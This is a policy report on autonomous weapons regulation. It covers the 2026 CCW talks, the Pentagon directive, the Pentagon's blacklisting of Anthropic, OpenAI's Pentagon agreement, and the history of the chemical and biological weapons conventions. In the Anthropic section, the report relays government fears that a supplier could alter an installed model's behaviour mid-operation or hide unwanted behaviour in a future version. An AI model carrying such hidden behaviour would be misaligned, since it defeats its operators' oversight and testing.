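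The group adopted its final report at the end of its last session. The report is dated 4 September 2026, although delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished in the early hours of the next day. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The definition stayed in the text, and before the group adopted it, In den Bosch strengthened it by putting an interpretation on record. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intentions or its main function. A drone that normally requires permission would therefore count if it also had a mode that did not. Without this reading, a government could exempt a weapon by describing its purpose differently.

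He also distinguished specific targets that people have chosen from types of target. Drones sent to destroy a particular formation of vehicles that officers have identified may fall outside the definition, but drones that look for anything matching a type fall within it. The raid on the radars would count, because the commander chose the type of target and the drones chose the individual vehicles.

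The definition is thus based on what a weapon can do, but the prohibitions mostly concern how it is used, so having the capability does not by itself make a weapon illegal.

The report also affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But delegates and outside groups described a long list of losses:

- The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited disappeared, according to Brazil and the ICRC.
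- References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability went too.
- Norway missed a requirement for human authorisation when a system materially changes its mission or targets.
- Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified weapons.
- References to design, development and ethics also disappeared, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).
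- The group dropped a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation.

The first loss matters most, because it removed one of the two bans that the ICRC wants. The other ban, on weapons that target people, had not been in the December draft. Losing traceability would also make violations harder to prove. If a drone has to record why it chose a target, investigators may be able to tell a programming error from an unlawful order.

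The Post, citing documents and people familiar with the talks, blamed American and Russian diplomats. Yu (2026) recounts in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that these diplomats revised the text intensively during the final 15 hours. According to a Chinese summary by 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as most delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Austria publicly complained, without naming countries, that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

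States also interpret the remaining text differently. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that human control does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. It also declared that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### Does existing law suffice?

ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. Their case is better than campaigners often admit. The law of war applies to every weapon, including those that nobody had imagined when states wrote it. A commander who releases a swarm of autonomous weapons must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. If she cannot do so with a particular weapon, using it is already illegal, even if software chooses the target.

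On this view, a new treaty would have little effect on armies that obey the law and none on those that ignore it. It might even lead to more deaths, since an autonomous weapon that can tell a tank from a bus may kill fewer civilians than unguided shells. Russia told other delegations that it sees great advantages of this kind. A ban based on today's technology could also keep armies from using safer weapons later.

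The main reply is that an autonomous weapon may leave nobody criminally responsible for the harm it does. The law of war places duties on states and people, and a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. When the drone hit the hospital's truck, the commander was trying to destroy a radar, and neither the programmer nor the manufacturer wanted to hit a hospital. Perhaps nobody could be convicted, although the state might still owe compensation. A treaty could partly fix this by making it illegal to launch a weapon that has not been properly tested or that cannot be stopped.

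General rules also leave open how accurately a commander must predict a weapon's behaviour and how long it may search for targets on its own. Austria fears that each country will answer these questions in its own way. States have adopted specific rules for mines and blinding lasers even though general law already applied to both.

The cuts in September weaken the argument that existing law is enough. They removed a ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, a ban that Brazil regards as a consequence of existing law. If existing law already contains that rule, a government should lose little by writing it down.

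A government might answer that the exact wording matters. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey never joined the 1977 protocol that contains the fullest version of many of these rules, and they may not want a text on autonomous weapons to bind them to it indirectly. That concern is reasonable, but it also means that states disagree about what existing law requires, which is a good reason to negotiate clearer rules.

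### Where governments stand

Most states want new rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. In October 2026, a new resolution received 163 votes in the same committee, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. These resolutions are not binding, so voting for one does not legally commit a government to new rules.

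A better measure is how many governments are ready to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states declared a "need for urgent action" (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

Delegations set out their positions at a preparatory meeting the week after the experts finished. The automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows how far apart they were:

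| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Further discussion, no new prohibitions or restrictions; each state decides how to exercise human control |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges of practice |
| India | Further deliberation, without stigmatising the technology |
| Israel | Further discussion, with the form of any result left open |
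| China | New rules within the CCW, under a mandate that everyone accepts |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the report and has broad support |
| France | Willing to negotiate, but also to accept another mandate |
| Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate now, preferably a binding protocol |

China has supported a ban, but a narrower one than the treaty's supporters want. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting weapons that combined several features, including that nobody could stop them after launch and that they killed indiscriminately. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and using it would already be illegal. China could therefore accept this ban, like the Lima statement on nuclear launches, without changing its plans.

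Singapore shares the hope for binding rules, but it argued that a premature treaty without the states that develop and operate autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. Supporters of negotiations answered that ten years of discussion had not persuaded those states and that more discussion would not either.

### The American directive

The United States has its own rules on autonomous weapons in Pentagon directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest publicly known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the armed forces to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way. It sets no minimum level of judgement, so a commander who chooses the area, the time and the type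 of target may have exercised enough.

The directive relies mainly on a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires another review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack, as long as a person supervises them and they select only objects as targets. An autonomous weapon designed to kill people would always need approval, but the directive does not ban it. The directive also does not cover autonomous cyberattacks or mines.

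This is a stricter rule on systems than anything in the CCW's drafts, because it applies before anyone has built the weapon. But the Pentagon checks its own compliance, and the deputy defence secretary can waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive also contains several ideas that American diplomats reportedly had removed in Geneva. It requires weapons to use technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and its ethical principles require AI to be traceable and reliable. So the United States was refusing to promise other countries what it already required of its own forces. Similarly, Britain, France and the United States voted against a UN resolution on human control of nuclear weapons even though it quoted their own policy.

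Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon's rules were about to change. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the experts' report was dated. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to 谭. In a June letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had warned about an update that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

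Congress could make the central phrase harder to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Until such a law passes, the president or the defence secretary can change the rule without anyone else's approval.

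The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Many such drones have remote pilots and would not count as autonomous weapons. But a pilot for each drone is expensive, so an army that buys drones by the hundred thousand has another reason, besides jamming, to make them more autonomous.

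### One week in Geneva

The CCW's Review Conference, held about every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is not neutral, but he quotes the successive drafts.

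Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Even so, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The wording then became weaker almost every time it changed:

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
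| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate", by consensus | An instrument |

Hardly anyone knew what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which parties attach protocols. The idea was one of several attempts to find wording that Russia and the United States could accept. By Friday night, supporters of a treaty had given up the promise of a binding result in order to keep the word "negotiate".

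Russia would not accept that either. Its chief delegate reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", the two tiers in most proposals. Both expressions disappeared within about an hour and a half.

The evidence against the United States is weaker for the last night than for September. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text during the week, but attributes the final objections to Russia alone. The Shenzhen understanding, which Bessent announced that same Friday, led to no known joint proposal in Geneva.

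In the end, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be binding or whether it would ban anything.

### An achievement or a delay

ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although she accepted that people could take a more pessimistic view. Her assessment has some merit. The experts' previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to produce the instrument itself. Russia and the United States agreed to that when either could have ended the talks. After the cuts in September, the parties at least have a shared definition, which they had lacked for a decade.

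An open mandate can also produce binding law. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded bombs and shells left after wars. The talks produced a legally binding protocol the following year.

Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it meant two more years of delay. The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, noted that the next talks would fall in the fourteenth year of discussion. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement in 2026.

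The second reading fits the evidence better. In 2002 the parties agreed to "negotiate", the word that Russia refused in 2026. Even a mandate to negotiate guarantees little, because the CCW's parties spent years negotiating on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones, and gave up in 2011 without a protocol. The new talks start with a weaker mandate, and every state that weakened the text in September and November can do so again in 2028. Armed forces will also have bought and used many more autonomous weapons by then, which will make a ban harder to accept.

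### The consensus rule and ways round it

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one party's objection can block a decision even if seventy others support it. Russia used this power to object to the agenda on Monday and to a single verb on Saturday.

Military powers take part in the CCW partly because its consensus rule prevents other states from outvoting them, and anything they accept there is more likely to influence what they do. But the rule also lets the states with the most to lose from a limit decide how strict it is. Supporters of a treaty have three ways around the rule.

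The mildest option is Article 8 of the CCW, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) suggested in August in case the Review Conference failed. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference and invite all states. Russia could not stop negotiations from starting, but it might still be able to block the final protocol, because the conference would adopt it in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus.

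A second possibility is the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. A few days later, supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons won 163 votes for their resolution in October, so they would probably have enough votes to do the same. But the General Assembly cannot force a state to join a treaty, and Russia and India have not joined the Arms Trade Treaty.

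Like-minded states could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as they did with landmines. After the states in the CCW agreed to only modest limits on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban, which they finished in little more than a year. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions that produced a treaty in 2008. Neither treaty includes the United States, Russia or China. The landmine ban still made the weapon less acceptable, and for many years some governments outside the treaty used and exported far fewer mines.

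That record has become less reassuring. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that several European states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. They had given up mines when they felt safe. A ban on autonomous weapons would be even harder to sustain, because many armies consider these weapons more useful than mines, and a country could return to them quickly by changing the software on drones it already owned.

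South Africa favours negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the CCW, because rival forums could deepen the divisions. Russia, India and South Korea also oppose parallel talks. Governments that negotiate elsewhere could write a much stricter treaty, perhaps with both of the ICRC's bans, but it would initially bind mainly countries that were not planning to build the weapons.

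## The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's limits on use

While American diplomats in Geneva were resisting new rules on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon was disputing a similar limit in its contract with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had supplied the US armed forces on condition that they did not use Claude for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both conditions. Anthropic refused, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether he acted lawfully.

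### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the most detailed public account and draws on emails and memos from both sides. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited the two uses at issue.

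Anthropic could enforce these prohibitions only through the contract. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if one of them had broken the terms. It also could not alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

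On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

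Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military to have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on commercial dealings. In early March the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic under two laws. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

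### Why Anthropic wanted the limits

The company objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei argued that such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers and need guardrails that do not exist yet. He wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on research to make them more reliable. Many campaigners object in principle to machines killing people, but Amodei's argument would allow Anthropic to drop the limit once the technology is good enough.

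Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept pace with AI. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to study these records by hand, an agency could follow only so many people. A model could combine the records with social media posts to profile everyone who attended a protest, possibly without breaking any law, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully might not prevent this.

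Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

### Why the Pentagon refused

The government mainly argued that the president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may do, because voters can remove them but not a company's executives. If another supplier opposed nuclear deterrence and forbade the navy to use its model for maintaining missile submarines, many people who sympathise with Anthropic would probably want the navy to refuse that condition. It is hard to accept Anthropic's veto on principle while rejecting the other supplier's.

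A limit set by a private company can also be impractical in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If his account is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for Anthropic to respond.

The other argument was about the supplier's control over its model. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the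 designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

In the California case, Anthropic dispelled the fear of a remote shutdown by showing that it cannot reach a model after installation. Government lawyers then argued that the company could hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. This argument is harder to dismiss, since tests might not reveal such behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing in May.

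But the same worry applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, and the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation under the second of the two laws.

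| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law of 2011 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Warning to Anthropic | Required before the designation | Allowed afterwards, given the urgency |
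| Outcome | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Much of her evidence came from the officials. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it had become a threat. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought the email was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

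Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and in his view that could count as manipulating the product even if the company had "noble intentions". Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, but this did not help its case because the Pentagon will need newer versions, which Anthropic also shapes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

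Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, and thought it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking the same label.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in the older law, but disagreed about why the government acted. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in military work. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

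On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

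Neither court was asked whether the two limits were wise. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from any supplier it chooses, so even if Anthropic won completely, the armed forces would not have to accept the company's terms.

### What OpenAI agreed to

A few hours after Hegseth announced the designation, he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle. Altman said he had assurances on both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts that observers suspected Altman's safeguards were weaker than those Hegseth had just rejected.

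OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to these limits among others:

- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- No one may "intentionally" use it for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data.

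The clause on weapons adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules, which do not require a person to approve each attack. If senior officials had approved the 200 drones in the earlier example, both Pentagon policy and the clause would probably allow the raid on the radars, even if OpenAI's model were choosing the individual vehicles. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably have prohibited the raid.

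OpenAI maintains that the government cannot loosen the limits by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". The difference could matter because the Pentagon has been ordered to update that directive.

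The surveillance clause is much stronger. OpenAI and the Pentagon added it on 2 March, after widespread criticism that the original terms were vague, according to The Intercept (2026). It covers bought data, which existing law leaves largely unrestricted. The Pentagon thus gave OpenAI a written limit close to one of the two it had refused Anthropic, although an agency could still argue that surveillance was an unintended by-product of another task. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

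OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps control of the safety filters and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the agreement does not allow. This is a good argument in the case of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for drones that remain connected.

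These controls also give OpenAI more power over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear of suppliers who can change their guardrails. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer all laboratories the same terms.

Google and xAI also received Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Hegseth's January order applies to their new contracts too. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

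### A company's limit and a legislature's

The Pentagon refused to let a supplier set these limits, so the dispute does not show that the United States would reject the same limits in a statute or a treaty. An official can consistently hold that Congress may forbid the armed forces to use autonomous weapons but Anthropic may not. Hegseth even called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met with the company.

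The government's deference to existing law, however, is more convincing on surveillance than on weapons, because Congress and the courts decide much of what counts as lawful surveillance. The most specific American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive, which the Pentagon can change even after promising to follow it. American opposition to a binding text in Geneva is much better evidence about whether the United States would accept a treaty than its dispute with Anthropic.

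The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's phrase on human judgement into law. But that phrase already permits some weapons that choose their own targets, so the bill would not restore the limit in Anthropic's contract.

If the appeals ruling stands, companies will have a strong reason not to build their own limits into models they sell to the armed forces. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A law that imposed the same limit on every supplier would largely solve this problem. The Pentagon could hardly treat one company as a threat for obeying the law, and a rival could not win the contract by offering a model without the limit.

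## Chemical and biological weapons: from banning use to banning possession

Anthropic's contract terms and most of the rules proposed in Geneva limit how armed forces may use AI they already have. Governments once had the same kind of rule for poison gas and germ warfare. In 1925 they agreed not to use either in war, and by 1993 they had banned the weapons themselves. The Global Call cites the resulting treaties as precedents, and they are the best-documented case of a ban on use that grew into a ban on possession.

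### What the Geneva Protocol left lawful

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 began as an American proposal, made at a conference on arms traffic that May, to ban exports of poison gas meant for war. Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces how this proposal became a ban on use. Many of the chemicals had ordinary industrial uses, and nobody had a good way to tell peaceful shipments from military ones. Countries without a chemical industry objected that an export ban would leave them helpless against neighbours who could make gas at home. The delegates concluded that a trade ban was nearly worthless unless every state first gave up gas warfare. They had no mandate to negotiate disarmament, so they banned use.

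Poland had bacteriological warfare added to the text. Its delegate argued that germs are cheap to produce in secret and that nobody can confine an epidemic to a battlefield.

The Protocol, barely a page long, prohibits using poisonous gases, similar materials and bacteriological methods in war. States could still develop, manufacture and stockpile these weapons without limit, and the text does not provide for inspections or penalties.

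The Protocol's parties also accepted the rule only "as between themselves". A state could therefore lawfully use gas against a country that had not joined, or against rebels. Many governments stated this in reservations when they ratified, and added that the rule would no longer bind them towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies did. For these states, the Protocol was a promise not to use chemical weapons first, which gave them a reason to keep such weapons, because they could not threaten to retaliate in kind without them. Most of these states have since withdrawn their reservations.

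The rule had a mixed record. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s although it was a party to the Protocol, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used chemical weapons in China. In Europe, neither side used gas on the battlefield during the Second World War. The United States had not ratified the Protocol either, but President Franklin Roosevelt promised that it would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. Fear of retaliation probably restrained the armies at least as much as the law did.

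### Why biological weapons went first

Diplomats tried and failed to ban the production of chemical and biological weapons in the 1930s. After World War II they continued to treat the two together until July 1969, when Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States replied that biological weapons presented fewer difficulties, according to the history of the negotiations in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Many states kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, the Americans argued, and would not give them up without reliable assurance that everyone else had done the same.

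On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally, limited American biological research to defence and ordered the military to plan the disposal of its biological weapons. He renounced only the first use of lethal chemical weapons, so the United States could still retaliate with them.

Nixon's government had concluded that germs made poor weapons. They take days to make anyone ill, they drift with the wind and they may infect the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It stood to gain from a ban, since germ weapons are cheap and could have given poorer countries a way to threaten it. Nixon did more than Biden and Xi did in Lima, because he ended an existing programme and gave up its stocks, but his armed forces could easily do without them.

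The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Its parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The word "never" removed the exception for retaliation. Parties had nine months to destroy the weapons they held. The convention does not expressly forbid use, but its parties later declared that use would violate it, since nobody can use a weapon without possessing it.

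### Iraq and the end of the Cold War

A ban on possessing chemical weapons took another twenty-one years. The stocks were much larger. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the EU's security research institute (EUISS), estimates that the two superpowers may have held more than 150,000 tonnes of agent in the last decade of the Cold War. By the 1970s and 1980s, about 25 states were developing chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

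During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used gas on a scale unseen since the First World War, although it was a party to the Geneva Protocol. Walker, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2010, dates serious treaty negotiations from April 1984, when Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft. A UN report on Iraqi attacks had appeared a month earlier. After Iraqi forces gassed thousands of Kurds at Halabja in 1988, France proposed an international conference on chemical weapons.

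Iraq had shown that a ban on use did not stop a government that expected to go unpunished. It had also given the superpowers a selfish reason to want a stronger rule, because a regional army with gas could threaten their own troops. As the Cold War was ending, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their stocks, and in 1990 to stop production and start destroying those stocks. Allen Holmes, the lead American negotiator, recalls surprisingly cooperative Soviet counterparts in an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997.

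The Geneva Protocol helped with this by keeping gas disreputable and giving the UN a legal basis for investigating the Iraqi attacks. But the ban on use did not lead to a ban on possession by itself. Each of the later conventions became possible only when the most powerful holders no longer much wanted the weapon.

### When chlorine is a weapon

Both conventions had to solve the problem that defeated the export ban in 1925. A treaty could not prohibit all toxic chemicals, because industry, farming and medicine depend on them. A list of the worst ones would not cover new agents that chemists might invent.

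The answer was the general-purpose criterion, which reverses the usual order of a prohibition. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder meets certain conditions. Article II, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reproduces it, leads to four questions:

1. Can the substance kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action, or is it an ingredient for making one that can?
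2. Does its holder intend it for a permitted purpose? These are peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement.
3. Is it a suitable type of chemical for that purpose?
4. Is the quantity suitable too?

If the first answer is yes and any other is no, the substance is a chemical weapon, even if it is still in a storage tank.

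Chlorine is a good test of a ban on possession because armies used it as a weapon in the First World War and waterworks use it to disinfect water. A waterworks that treats 50 million litres a day with two milligrams of chlorine per litre needs 100 kilograms a day, or about three tonnes a month.

| Holding | Chemical weapon? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes of chlorine at the waterworks | No | A month's supply for a permitted purpose |
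| 300 tonnes at the same waterworks | Yes, unless there is another lawful use for it | More than eight years' supply |
| One cylinder of chlorine that soldiers have fitted to a bomb | Yes | Hostile purpose, however small the amount |
| A few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, in a laboratory that tests gas masks | No | Protective purpose and a fitting amount |
| A few grams of sarin at the waterworks | Yes | Sarin is no use for treating water |

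The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what inspectors monitor. Chlorine is not on them, but OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon is covered, listed or not. New chemicals are therefore unlikely to make the ban outdated. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot observe purpose directly and have to infer it from quantities, equipment and records.

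The permitted purposes also contain a compromise on tear gas, which police may use on rioters but armies may not use as a method of warfare. The treaty therefore relies partly on a rule about use, even though it bans possession.

The biological convention uses an earlier version of the same test. It prohibits germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A hospital may therefore keep anthrax samples for diagnosis but not barrels of dried spores.

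### A treaty without inspectors and a treaty with them

The Biological Weapons Convention did not create a body to carry out inspections. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text in 1971, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate.

The Soviet Union soon proved the French right. It had helped write the convention and was one of the three governments that formally held its documents. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became part of a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the American and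 Soviet governments argued about the outbreak until the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The lack of inspections also harmed the side that complied. Soviet officials believed that the United States had never stopped its own programme, and this belief encouraged the Soviet one, according to work by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Americans had no agreed way to prove them wrong. States spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties to the convention, which still has no inspectors.

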